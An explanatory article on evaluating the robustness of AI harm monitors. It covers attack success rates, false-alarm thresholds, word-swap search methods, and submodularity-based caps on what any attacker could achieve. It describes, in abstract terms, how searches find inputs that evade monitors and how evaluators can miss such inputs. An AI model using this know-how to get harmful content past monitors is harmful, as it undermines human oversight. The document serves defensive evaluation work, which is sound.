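# How strong an attack search must be before a monitor's robustness claim means anything

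## What does it mean to say that a monitor is robust?

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. It scores this material for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) use monitors to catch harmful requests and answers that the main model fails to refuse. Some monitors are language models that read the text. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. The operator decides what happens after a flag. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that stops an answer midway once its score passes the threshold.

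Anyone who wants a forbidden answer has a reason to keep rewording the request until the monitor lets it through. The problem predates chatbots; a survey of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 showing that altered messages could get past simple spam filters. Developers therefore test their monitors by attacking them. A person or program tries many versions of a harmful input, and if the monitor flags every one, the developers may well call it robust. That word can cover several claims, and a failed attack supports some of them much better than others.

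### Thresholds and false alarms

Monitors make two kinds of mistake. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on LLMs, defines the miss rate as the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate as the share of benign cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful cases but also flags more benign ones.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 benign ones, all about computer security. At one threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.00% of the benign ones. At a looser threshold, the same probe caught 78.7% and flagged 5.73%. At the loosest possible threshold, the monitor would be perfectly robust because it would flag every input, but the product would be unusable.

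A robustness figure means little without a false-alarm rate, because "any monitor catches more by flagging more" (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*). They tested whether probes detect harm better than a model's own refusals do, setting each probe's threshold to flag exactly as many benign prompts as the model had refused. At that matched rate, probes that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the refusals.

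Anthropic's attack hours and low refusal rate come from different versions of its system, so a reader cannot combine them into one claim. Sharma and colleagues put a prototype through more than 3,000 estimated hours of human attack, but that prototype had substantially elevated refusal rates. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic.

A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on the kind of benign traffic it sees. Alfano and colleagues chose their looser setting so that the probe would flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set. That setting then flagged 5.73% of the benign security questions but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A well-chosen threshold does not make the score itself harder to fool. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends calibrating a single threshold as a simple and effective method, but warns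 that the monitor inherits any weakness to attack in the underlying score.

### A failed attack has two explanations

A monitor is robust if no input evades it. An evading input is one that is within the allowed changes and still harmful, but that the monitor does not flag. One such input refutes a claim of robustness, but no comparably short evidence can prove the claim, because it covers every input an attacker might try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

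*Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a theoretical paper on monitors that judge whole conversations, describes a monitor by its worst-case error rates. The monitor has some probability of passing each unsafe conversation as safe, and the worst-case miss rate is the highest of these probabilities. If the monitor involves no randomness, each probability is either 0 or 1, so a single missed conversation puts the worst-case miss rate at 100%.

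When an attack search finds nothing, either the classifier is robust or evading inputs exist and the attack is too weak to find them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, where they compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. They argue that evaluators should assume a defence is not robust until shown otherwise, just as mathematicians do not accept a theorem without a proof. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, faced the same two explanations when attacks on chatbots failed. They found that those attacks also missed most of the inputs that brute force had shown to exist. Evaluators can use tests like this to tell the two explanations apart, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much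 weight to give a search that finds nothing.

Real attackers also have limits, so a monitor seems to be doing its job if evading inputs exist but nobody can find them. Calling that monitor robust, however, means that attackers can't find evading inputs, rather than that none exist.

### Three claims under one word

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) draws the relevant distinctions for image classifiers, and they also apply to monitors. Let x be a harmful input, and let m(x) be 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor flags it. Let N(x) be the search space, which contains x and every changed version that an attack may try, all still harmful. Let f be a particular attack, and f(x) the version it returns. E stands for the average over harmful inputs.

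The table applies this to an invented spam filter and 1,000 spam messages. The filter misses 20 of them as written. An attack finds a version that gets past the filter for 100 of the messages, and an all-knowing attacker could find one for 400.

| Claim | Quantity that should be near zero | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful inputs rarely get through | E[m(x)] | 2% |
| The search space holds no evading input | E[max of m(x′) over all x′ in N(x)] | 40% |
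| An attacker with this algorithm and budget finds no evading input | E[m(f(x))] | 10% |

Papers usually report the 10%, the share of test cases on which the attack succeeds, called the attack success rate (ASR). A worst-case claim depends on the 40%. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between them, here 30 percentage points, the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The ASR can never exceed the true worst case, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is. Sampling error in an ordinary test score is as likely to make a model look slightly worse as slightly better.

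Good results on typical inputs are even weaker evidence about the worst case. In the 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

A failed search directly supports the claim about a limited attacker, but that claim no longer applies once someone brings a better algorithm or a bigger budget. The result also depends on how successes are counted. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated agent from the security company Gray Swan had made against their main model. Before monitoring, an estimated 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With the probe at its looser setting, 0.56% would have succeeded without a flag by the end of the successful turn. However, 16 of the 88 types of harmful behaviour (18%) still had at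 least one unflagged success, and this figure matters to a user who needs only one. The agent had attacked the model alone, with no feedback from the monitor. The result therefore concerns recorded attacks, as the researchers point out, and an attacker who tuned inputs against the probe might do better.

### What a testable claim contains

A claim is worth testing only if some experiment could contradict it. Carlini and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) further divides capability into the attacker's knowledge, the constraints that apply and the compute the attack needs. A full claim about a monitor's robustness specifies the search space, the attacker's access, the search algorithm, the search budget, the criterion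 for success and the false-alarm rate.

For the invented spam filter, such a claim could be that an attacker finds an evading version of no more than 10% of spam messages when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary mail. The attacker sees the filter's scores, may replace each word with one of five synonyms, and uses beam search (explained below) with at most 10,000 queries per message. A version counts only if human readers still call it spam. Anyone with the filter can check this claim. Getting past the filter by putting the text in an image would not refute the claim, but might show that the claim is too narrow to be very useful.

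An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the search space. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier that sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative. The same greedy search on the same classifier succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with one set of permitted synonyms and constraints, and on 93.2% with another. They complain that many papers change the search space and the algorithm together, so no one can tell which of the two raised the success rate.

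Attackers differ in how much access they have to the monitor. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its internal design; a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries; and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. An attacker with the full weights can compute derivatives to see which words the score depends on. An attacker who sees only scores can still check how the score changes after each edit and work towards the threshold step by step. An attacker who sees only the decision, "flagged" or "not flagged", gets no direct sign of having come close, so the search generally takes many more queries.

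*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) assumes an attacker who receives no feedback from the detector, and measures the probability that a harmful response goes unflagged at a fixed false-alarm rate. Without feedback, that probability does not rise from one query to the next. This assumption may be realistic, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on a secret design and recommend testing against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

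The criterion for a successful attack can change the result a good deal. Rewording a harmful request may get it past a monitor only because the new version is no longer harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's Gemini models, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and the model's response is at least as harmful as a baseline response from a version of Gemini without safety training. Kaur makes the general point that a measured harm rate depends on the whole set-up, so changing the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

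### Counting the search space

The obvious way to settle a worst-case claim is to try every input in the search space. For word swaps, Yoo and colleagues give the size of the space. Take a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes. Every word can stay as it is or become one of its substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word and (T+1)^W combinations. One of these is the original text, so the number of changed versions is

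(T+1)^W − 1.

A text of 20 words with 5 substitutes for each word has 6^20 − 1 altered versions, or about 3.66 × 10^15. At a thousand queries per second, an evaluator would need about 116,000 years to try them all. For 100 words, the count is about 6.5 × 10^77. Constraints on meaning and grammar remove some of these versions, but freer edits, such as rewriting whole sentences, add many more.

Tight limits on the edits can make it feasible again to check every version. If the attacker may change at most three of the 20 words, only 147,350 versions remain, and the same evaluator can check them all in about two and a half minutes. Most interesting search spaces are much bigger than this, so attackers and evaluators use search algorithms that examine a tiny part of the space and try to choose that part well.

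An attack search might try to flip a film-review classifier's label from positive to negative by swapping in synonyms. Greedy search scores every possible single swap, keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in "positive", and repeats until the label flips or no words are left to change. For the 20-word text, it scores at most 100 versions in the first round, 95 in the next and so on, for a total of at most 1,050, or about one in every 3.5 trillion possible versions. A variant that needs only about 120 queries first ranks the words by importance, for example by deleting each in turn and measuring how the score changes. It then swaps them in that order.

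Beam search keeps the best b partly changed reviews after each round, so greedy search is the case b = 1. With b = 8, the maximum for the 20-word review rises to 7,700 queries. The wider beam can keep a swap that looks mediocre at first but works well with a later one.

Population-based methods keep a group of altered reviews. A genetic algorithm changes a word in each and combines parts of the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation mixes each review with its own best version so far and with the best in the group. Yoo and colleagues ran both methods with groups of 60 reviews for up to 20 rounds.

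Gradient-guided search needs access to the classifier's weights because it uses derivatives to estimate how the output would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. The estimate is only a rough guide, since replacing a word changes those numbers by more than a small amount. Some methods use the estimate to pick replacement words, while the version that Yoo and colleagues tested uses it only to decide which words to change first. Like the other methods, gradient-guided search is a heuristic, so it may stop without finding an evading version even when one exists among the candidates it never scored.

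## When is greedy search guaranteed to come close to the worst case?

If a monitor's score has diminishing returns, a theorem from 1978 limits how far greedy search can fall short of the worst case. An evaluator can then use the best result of a failed greedy attack to calculate a cap on what any attacker could achieve with the same permitted changes.

### The attack as a choice of positions

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) puts attacks on text classifiers into a form that the theorem covers. Each word has a list of permitted substitutes, and the attacker may change words at up to m positions. For any set S of positions, f(S) is the best result the attacker can get by changing words only at those positions. Lei and colleagues measure the result by the classifier's output for the attacker's target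 label. For a monitor, f(S) can be the largest fall in the suspicion score, so changing nothing gives f(∅) = 0.

Suppose a monitor gives a harmful message a score of 0.90 and flags anything above 0.30. An attacker must lower the score by at least 0.60 to evade it. If f(S) is below 0.60 for every set S of m positions, no version of this message in the search space evades the monitor.

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They imagine a text in which each word has one of the numbers, and replacing a word changes its number to zero. The attacker's result depends on how close the sum of the remaining numbers is to the target, so anyone who could always find the best attack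 could also solve subset sum.

Some classifiers are much easier to attack than the one in that proof. If each word contributed to the score independently, an attacker could find the best substitute at each position and keep the m substitutes that lower the score most. Lei and colleagues point out that some gradient-guided attacks in effect assume this, because they replace the classifier with a linear approximation. The attacker can then solve the approximate problem exactly, but the solution may be a poor attack on the real classifier.

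### Diminishing returns

The first of the theorem's two conditions is that f is monotone, meaning that adding positions to a set never makes the fall smaller. This holds here because an attacker who is allowed to change an extra word can leave it unchanged.

It must also be submodular, which is the formal name for diminishing returns. The marginal gain of a position p is the amount that it adds to f when the attacker may change p as well. In a submodular function, p adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. If A is contained in B and p is in neither, then

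f(A ∪ {p}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {p}) − f(B).

Suppose a monitor adds up suspicious cues, and a swap at any of three positions removes some of them. The swaps at positions 2 and 3 each remove cues worth 0.30, with no overlap between them. The swap at position 1 removes cues worth 0.32. The swap at position 2 would also remove half of that value (0.16), and the swap at position 3 would remove the other half. The total value removed is a submodular function of the set of swaps, because a swap can only remove cues that are still there.

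Now suppose the attacker can change two words. Greedy search changes position 1 first because that produces the largest single fall. Changing either of the other positions then adds only 0.14, and the search ends at 0.46. Changing positions 2 and 3 instead would have produced a fall of 0.60, enough to evade the monitor. Greedy search can therefore miss an evading input even when returns diminish, but the theorem limits how far short of the largest possible fall it can end.

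Without diminishing returns, there is no such limit. Two swaps might do nothing separately but lower the score by 0.60 together, and greedy search would then have no basis for choosing either. Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of neural classifier, but their proof doesn't establish how closely real monitors fit the condition.

### Why greedy search reaches 63% of the best result

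Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that m steps of greedy search reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) of the best possible value. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

Let O be a best set of m positions, and let OPT be its value, f(O). Let S_i be the set that greedy search has chosen after i steps. Because f is monotone, adding all of O to S_i would bring the value to at least OPT. Now add the positions in O one at a time. By diminishing returns, each adds no more than it would have added to S_i alone. It also adds no more than greedy search's next choice, which by definition has the largest marginal gain. Since O has m positions,

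OPT − f(S_i) ≤ m × [f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i)].

Each greedy step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks to at most (1 − 1/m) times its previous size. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m times OPT, which is less than 1/e, or about 36.8%, of OPT.

With m = 5 and OPT = 0.60, the first step must produce a fall of at least 0.12. That leaves a gap of at most 0.48. The second step must close at least a fifth of that gap, which brings the total fall to at least 0.216. After five steps the total is at least 0.403, or 67.2% of the best result. This is higher than 63.2% because m is small. Faenza (2021), in *Submodular functions*, gives the exact guarantee as 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m, which is 75% for two changes and 65.1% for ten. In the example with three positions, greedy search reached 77% of the best result, which is close to the 75% minimum for two changes.

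Nemhauser and Wolsey showed in 1978 that 1 − 1/e is the best ratio an algorithm can guarantee for every monotone submodular function if it learns about f only by querying its value on sets, unless the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in the number of positions. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Feige proved a related limit in 1998, which holds even when the algorithm has the function's formula. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

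These results concern guarantees that hold for every function of this kind. But beam search may well find a better attack than greedy search on a particular monitor, and an evaluator should want to know about that attack.

### From a failed attack to a cap on every attack

The theorem is usually a reassurance for people who want a large value, such as engineers placing sensors. An evaluator can use it the other way round. If greedy search achieves a fall of g, then g is at least 63.2% of OPT, so

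OPT ≤ g / 0.632.

An attacker needs a fall of 0.60 to evade the monitor. If greedy search achieves only 0.30, the best attack in the search space achieves at most 0.47, so no evading version exists. If greedy search achieves 0.45, it still fails, but the best attack could achieve up to 0.71, so an evading version may exist. If greedy search achieves anything between 0.379 and 0.60, it fails to evade the monitor, but the theorem doesn't show that a better search would fail too.

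A report that says only "the attack failed" therefore leaves out the size of the fall, which is needed to tell whether the monitor is proven robust. Two monitors could both withstand every greedy attack, one with falls of about 0.30 and the other with falls of about 0.55, but only the first would be proven robust.

The cap holds for any attacker who stays within the search space, even one with the monitor's weights and unlimited computing power. This is a much stronger result than the usual claim, which covers only one algorithm and budget.

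Each cap applies to one text, so a claim about a monitor needs many caps. Suppose a greedy attack on the invented spam filter finds evading versions of 100 of the 1,000 spam messages, and the caps rule out evasion for another 550. The remaining 350 may or may not have evading versions, so the share of messages that do is between 10% and 45%. A better search could raise the lower figure, and tighter caps could reduce the upper one.

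### What more steps buy

The same proof works if greedy search continues beyond m steps, because each extra step still closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap between the current value and the value of the best m-change attack. After k steps, greedy search has therefore reached at least 1 − e^(−k/m) of OPT. The last column of the table applies this bound to the monitor that an attacker can evade with a fall of 0.60.

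| Greedy steps | Guaranteed share of the best m-change attack | Evasion is impossible if the greedy fall is below |
|---|---|---|
| m | 63.2% | 0.379 |
| 2m | 86.5% | 0.519 |
| 3m | 95.0% | 0.570 |
| 5m | 99.3% | 0.596 |

Suppose the attacker may change ten words, and greedy search achieves a fall of 0.45 after ten steps. The evaluator runs it for another ten steps, and the fall grows only to 0.50. Dividing 0.50 by 0.865 caps the fall from any ten-word change at 0.58, which is too small to evade the monitor.

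The longer run only provides a measurement. It doesn't count as an attack, because a text with twenty changes is outside the search space, and getting such a text past the monitor wouldn't show that ten changes are enough.

More steps don't always lower the cap, because the fall grows along with the guaranteed share. If the fall is 0.30 after m steps and 0.45 after 2m, the cap rises from 0.47 to 0.52. Both caps are valid, so the evaluator can use the lower one.

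### A tighter cap for a single input

The 63% guarantee holds even for the worst submodular function. An evaluator who has just attacked a particular text knows more, because the last round of scoring shows how much each further change would help. If none would help much, the search has probably found an attack close to the strongest possible one.

Faenza's notes contain the inequality that makes this precise. For a monotone submodular function, the value of any set O is at most the value of any other set S, plus the marginal gain at S of each position in O that S lacks. An attacker with m changes can do no better than pick the m positions with the largest gains, so

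OPT ≤ f(S) + the sum of the m largest marginal gains at S.

In the earlier example, the search achieved 0.45 after ten steps. The evaluator scores every remaining position once more and finds that the ten largest gains add up to 0.06. The cap is therefore 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51, so the evaluator can rule out evasion without running another ten steps. If the gains had added up to 0.20, the cap would have been 0.65 and the evaluator could not have ruled out evasion.

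The set S can be any set, including the empty set. When S is empty, the cap is the sum of the m largest falls that single positions can produce. Computing the cap takes only 100 queries for a text of 20 words with five substitutes each, and if the sum is below 0.60, the evaluator doesn't need to run an attack. However, the cap is often loose because it counts overlapping effects several times.

A better method is to calculate a cap on the worst case at every step of the greedy search and keep the smallest. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) does this for problems in which some elements use up more of a fixed allowance than others, as changing a key word might for an attacker. When all elements use up the same amount, the scores the search has already collected are enough to calculate the caps. The smallest cap is never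 higher than g/0.632, because the proof of the 63% guarantee relies on the same inequality at each step.

*Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Qian and Singer, 2021) develops a tighter method called Dual, which calculates a lower limit on how many elements any solution would need to reach a given value. For a monitor, this would be a lower limit on how many words an attacker must change to cause a fall of 0.60. If that limit is more than m, the attacker can't evade the monitor within the rules.

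In tests of Dual on eight combinations of data and objective, such as choosing films to recommend and placing temperature sensors, greedy search almost always reached at least 85% of the best possible value and often more than 95%. The true optimum could also be calculated for two of the problems. Greedy search reached more than 99% of it when choosing users to spread information on YouTube, and between 95% and 98% when placing drivers to meet demand for Uber rides.

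None of these problems was an attack on a classifier, and all the objectives were submodular, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that greedy search gets within 5% of the worst case on a monitor. But the results suggest that the general cap is often much too cautious and that a cap for each input is worth calculating.

A tighter guarantee uses curvature, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the effects of different changes overlap. If every position keeps at least half of its separate effect after the attacker has changed all the others, the curvature c is at most 0.5. Dutta and colleagues show that greedy search achieves at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best attack's fall, or 78.7% for c = 0.5. If greedy search achieved a fall of 0.45, the best attack could then achieve at most 0.57, which would rule out evasion. However, measuring c exactly means finding the best combination of substitutes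 across almost the whole text, which is a bigger search than the original attack.

### When each substitution is final

So far, f(S) has stood for the best combination of substitutes at the positions in S. A search that uses this function must reconsider its earlier word choices every time it adds a position. For the 20-word text with five substitutes per word, choosing ten positions this way can take about 677 million queries. The usual greedy attack keeps every substitution it makes, so it needs at most 775 queries.

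That saving changes the mathematical problem. The search now chooses position-substitute pairs, with at most one for each position. The 20-word text has 100 such pairs.

Mathematicians call this kind of rule a partition matroid. In any matroid, removing elements from a permitted set leaves a permitted set. If one permitted set is larger than another, you can always add some element of the larger to the smaller and still have a permitted set. Both properties still hold when the total is limited to m changes, because an attack with more changes must alter some position that an attack with fewer leaves alone.

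Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that plain greedy search guarantees only half of the best value under a general matroid constraint. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) contrasts this with the 1 − 1/e guarantee that holds when the only constraint is a limit on the number of elements.

Greedy search can miss the best attack even when a text has only two changeable words. Suppose that at position 1, substitute a removes a cue worth 0.30 and another worth 0.01, while substitute b removes a different cue worth 0.30. At position 2, the only substitute removes the same 0.30 cue as a. Greedy search picks a first, for a fall of 0.31. It can then no longer use b, and the swap at position 2 adds nothing. The best attack uses b at position 1 and the substitute at position 2, for a fall of 0.60, so greedy search achieves only 52% of the largest possible fall.

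An evaluator who divided 0.31 by 0.632 would get a cap of 0.49 and wrongly conclude that no attack could evade the monitor. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes word-swap attacks as a partition-matroid problem but still gives 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as the guarantee for plain greedy search, which the two-word example disproves.

The proof of the one-half guarantee matches each pair in the best attack with a different greedy step. If greedy search changed the same position, match the pair with that step, and match any left over with the remaining steps in any order. Each pair was still available when greedy search took the matching step, so its gain at that point was no larger than the gain greedy search achieved. By diminishing returns, its gain on top of the finished greedy attack is no larger either. Adding the whole of the best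 attack to the greedy one could therefore at most double the fall:

OPT ≤ 2g.

With this cap, a greedy fall of 0.30 no longer proves that the monitor is safe, because the best attack could reach 0.60, the fall the attacker needs. The evaluator needs a greedy result below 0.30 or a tighter cap for the particular text.

The conditions also become harder to meet. A committed swap can raise the suspicion score, so f is no longer monotone by construction. The proof combines the greedy attack with the best one, and the combination may put two different words in the same position, which no real text can do. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the scores of real texts can be extended to these impossible ones without breaking diminishing returns.

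A more elaborate algorithm, continuous greedy, restores the 1 − 1/e guarantee for a matroid. Dutta and colleagues list this guarantee as the best possible, though achieving it takes much more computation. The algorithm gives each element a probability, raises the probabilities gradually, and estimates the effect by sampling random sets. For word swaps, some of those sets would contain two words for one position, and a monitor has no score for them. An evaluator would need another rule for scoring these sets before using the algorithm on text.

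## Do the conditions for that guarantee hold for real monitors?

The conditions probably don't hold for real monitors. The 63% guarantee needs a score with diminishing returns, and the known proofs for text classifiers cover only two kinds of small network. Modern monitors break most of the assumptions, and researchers have found violations in larger classifiers. A weaker guarantee covers scores that come close to having diminishing returns, but it depends on a number that is very hard to measure.

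### Two theorems about small networks

The theorems that Lei and colleagues prove concern attacks that raise the output for a target label, which for a monitor is "harmless".

One of their theorems covers a simplified convolutional network. Each filter in this network reads the text through short windows of words and produces a number for each window, which an activation function then transforms. The network keeps only the largest number that each filter produces, and its output is a weighted sum of these maxima. The theorem assumes that:

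- the network has no dropout (randomly switching off some units) and no softmax (a final step that turns raw outputs into probabilities);
- the activation function never decreases as its input rises;
- the windows do not overlap;
- no output weight is negative;
- no permitted substitution lowers any filter's response.

Keeping only the maximum tends to produce diminishing returns. If one swap has already raised a filter's maximum to 0.8, another swap that produces 0.7 elsewhere in the text adds nothing.

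The other theorem covers a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries a hidden state from each word to the next. Here the hidden state is a single number h, and each step computes

h_t = φ(w × h_{t−1} + the current word's contribution + b).

The output is the last hidden state times a weight y. The theorem assumes that w and y are positive and that the activation function φ is concave and non-decreasing, so each equal increase in its input raises its output by no more than the one before. Once one swap has raised the hidden state, other swaps therefore add less. Concavity is hard to satisfy because the popular activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is convex, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs.

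The networks in Lei and colleagues' own experiments fall outside these theorems, because the recurrent network had 512 hidden units and the convolutional network used 5% dropout while under attack.

### The convolutional theorem claims too much

The convolutional theorem holds when each window contains one word and each word has one substitute. It can fail outside that case, even if the network meets every assumption.

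Suppose a filter reads two words, its raw response starts at −1, and swapping either word adds 1. After one swap the raw response is 0, so the ReLU output is still 0. After both swaps the output is 1. The second swap adds more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The published proof does not account for this because it treats a window of several words as a single word.

Diminishing returns can also fail when a word has a second substitute. Suppose filters A, B and C each read one word at a time and start at 0, and the output is the sum of their maxima. At position 1, one substitute raises A and B to 1, while the other raises only C to 1. The substitute at position 2 raises A to 1, and the one at position 3 raises B to 1. An attacker who can change only position 1 gets an output of 2, and being able to change position 3 as well adds nothing. But if the attacker can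 already change positions 1 and 2, adding position 3 raises the best output from 2 to 3, because positions 2 and 3 raise A and B, which lets the attacker use position 1 to raise C. The proof fails here because it treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences.

The recurrent theorem avoids this problem because, with a single hidden number and positive weights, the best substitute at each position doesn't depend on what the attacker does elsewhere.

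### What transformers change

Most current monitors are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, or probes that read a transformer's activations.

| Assumption | Typical transformer monitor |
|---|---|
| Windows do not overlap | Attention combines information from many words, so the effect of a swap depends on the rest of the text |
| Output weights are non-negative; recurrent weights are positive | Weights have either sign |
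| No substitution lowers a filter's response | A swap usually raises some internal values and lowers others |
| The hidden state is one number | Each word has hundreds or thousands of numbers |
| The activation is non-decreasing and, for the recurrent network, concave | Common activations such as GELU dip before they rise and are not concave |
| There is no softmax | Attention uses softmax, and the output often passes through softmax or a sigmoid |

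A score can still have diminishing returns when an assumption is broken, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But the issue in the last row of the table can cause a failure by itself.

Suppose three swaps each lower a monitor's raw output by 2, regardless of which others are made. On the raw scale the effects add up, so greedy search finds the best attack. Now suppose a sigmoid turns the raw output of 4.6 into a suspicion score of 0.99. One swap lowers the score to 0.93, two to 0.65 and three to 0.20. Each swap lowers the score more than the one before, by about 0.06, then 0.28, then 0.45.

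This could easily mislead an evaluator. The cap in the previous section that takes the least computation adds up the largest falls that single changes produce, which here gives about 0.18. Reaching a threshold of 0.30 takes a fall of 0.69, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that three swaps can't evade the monitor. Working with the raw outputs avoids this mistake. An evaluator who has only the probabilities can recover the raw outputs by reversing the sigmoid, provided the monitor reports enough decimal places.

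### Two changes that work only together

Other interactions remain whichever scale is used for the scores. Suppose a monitor combines two detectors, A and B, and reports the higher score. Both detectors score a harmful message at 0.90, and the threshold is 0.30. One permitted change lowers A's score to 0.20 without affecting B's, and another lowers B's score to 0.20 without affecting A's.

| Changes made | Detector A | Detector B | Monitor's score |
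|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First only | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second only | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Greedy search tries each change on its own and stops because none lowers the monitor's score. Dividing that fall of 0 by 0.632 gives a cap of 0, so the evaluator would report that no attack can lower the score, even though two changes together are enough to evade the monitor.

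The result depends on how the monitor combines its detectors. If it averaged them, each change would lower the score by 0.35 and greedy search would find both. If it flagged only messages that both detectors flag, either change alone would evade it. Flagging when any detector fires is a natural way to catch more harm, but it hides progress from a search that uses only the combined score. An evaluator with access to the separate scores can search on their average instead, then check any candidate against the monitor's real rule.

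Real classifiers show interactions too, though less extreme ones. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives an example from an attack on BERT, an early transformer, trained to classify film reviews. One word change added 0.0024 to the attacker's objective when made after a small set of changes, but 0.0281, nearly twelve times as much, when made after a larger set that contained the first. The larger set also scored lower than the smaller one, so the objective wasn't monotone either. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* also reports a violation of diminishing returns in an attack on BERT. These examples show that the exact condition fails for those classifiers, but not how common or large the violations are.

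### A weaker guarantee

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced a measure of how close a function comes to having diminishing returns. Their submodularity ratio, γ, compares the gains from adding positions separately with the gain from adding them together. It is the largest number for which every pair of sets S and T satisfies

sum of the separate gains at S from each position in T but not in S ≥ γ × [f(S ∪ T) − f(S)].

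For a monotone function, γ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the function is submodular. In the two-detector example, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 0.70, so γ = 0. In the sigmoid example, the separate falls add up to 0.18 and the joint fall is 0.79, so γ is at most 0.22.

The proof of the 63% guarantee needs only one change. Each greedy step now closes at least γ/m of the remaining gap, instead of 1/m, so after m steps greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result. The last column below again uses a monitor that an attacker can evade with a fall of 0.60.

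| γ | Guaranteed share of the best attack | Evasion is impossible if the greedy fall is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.379 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.330 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.236 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.057 |
| 0 | 0% | no such value |

A longer search can make up for a low γ, as long as γ is above 0. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) notes that its guarantee extends to searches that pick more elements than the limit allows. With γ = 0.5, 2m steps restore the 63% guarantee. With γ = 0.1, it takes 10m steps, so for a ten-word attack the text must have at least 100 changeable words.

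The cap for a single text changes similarly, because the evaluator must divide the sum of the remaining gains by γ. In the previous section, a search achieved a fall of 0.45 and the ten largest remaining gains added up to 0.06. With γ = 0.5, the cap becomes 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57, which still rules out evasion. The evaluator only needs to prove that γ is above 0.4 here.

Bian and colleagues also extend curvature to functions that aren't submodular. Their curvature, α, is the smallest number such that every change keeps at least a share 1 − α of its gain, whatever other changes the attacker adds. They prove that greedy search reaches at least

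(1 − e^(−αγ))/α

of the best result, and that no better guarantee in terms of these two numbers is possible. Low curvature helps only a little. With γ = 0.5, the guarantee is 39% at the highest curvature (α = 1), 44% at α = 0.5 and 50% as α approaches 0. If γ is 0, the guarantee is 0 at any curvature.

All these formulas assume a monotone function and a simple limit on the number of changes, so they apply to the version of f that reconsiders earlier word choices, but not directly to the usual attack, in which each substitution is final. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) extends curvature to non-monotone functions, but only if they are submodular.

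### Greedy search often does better than its guarantee

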